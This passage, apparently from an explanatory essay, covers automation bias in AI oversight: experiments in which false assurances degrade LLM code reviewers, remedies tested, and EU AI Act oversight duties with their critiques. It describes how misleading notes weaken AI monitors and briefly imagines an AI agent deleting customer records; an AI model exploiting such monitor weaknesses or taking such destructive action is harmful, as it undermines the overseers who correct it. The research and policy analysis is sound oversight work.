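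False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked, like the students who left a gauge unread because their aid had reported nothing.

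Liu and Gao also tried versions of the remedies that researchers use with people. Presenting the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only about 8 points on new ones, a gain that could be chance. Having the model commit to a verdict before seeing the notes did little against false assurances. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes the code contradicted worked better, raising accuracy on new functions from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

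This matters for plans to have several reviewers check the same work in turn. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors and a second independently catches 80% of the rest, 40 of every 1,000 errors get through. If the first reviewer's approval lowers the second's detection rate by 19 percentage points, as the worst false assurances did, 78 get through. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would avoid that loss, though both might still miss the same kinds of errors.

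People overseeing AI reviewers don't need to judge every output themselves, but they need to know how good the reviewers are. They can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, and they should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject. In a related approach, AI advisers debate each other and a person still makes the final decision.

### What Article 14 requires

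The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select applicants. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

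These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's emphasis on making overseers aware of automation bias. Providers may treat this as a duty to include a notice in the instructions. The duty also falls on providers, while deployers control many of the causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure. And a warning could lead overseers to reject too many correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk to keep humans in control of decisions.

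Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak remedy when the AI is more capable than its overseer, because an overseer who knows that people tend to over-rely on AI still doesn't know which outputs are wrong.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, and courts often cannot independently establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony, for example about whether time stamps show that an overseer spent too little time on each decision. Bias is even harder to prove when the system is very reliable, because a careful overseer would also have accepted most of the outputs that later turned out to be wrong.

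The duty may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Agudo and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that such systems are harmless, since people who had already judged a case correctly often changed their answer after seeing the AI's.

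### Awareness and the power to stop

One could reply to these criticisms that Article 14 requires much more than awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that because the article requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce automation bias. The article also requires that overseers be able to override and stop the system.

The power to stop an AI is valuable partly because people can use it without knowing the right answer. An engineer who sees an AI agent start to delete customer records can halt it without knowing why it is doing so. But an overseer needs some sign of trouble, and according to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, people can intervene effectively only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have the control to do so. Giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. A stop button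 won't help with a subtly wrong diagnosis that looks right to every doctor who reads it, unless a test, an AI reviewer or later outcomes reveal the problem.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to consider it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Such tests would also need to measure how often overseers reject correct outputs. Otherwise a provider could pass by making its overseers suspicious of everything.
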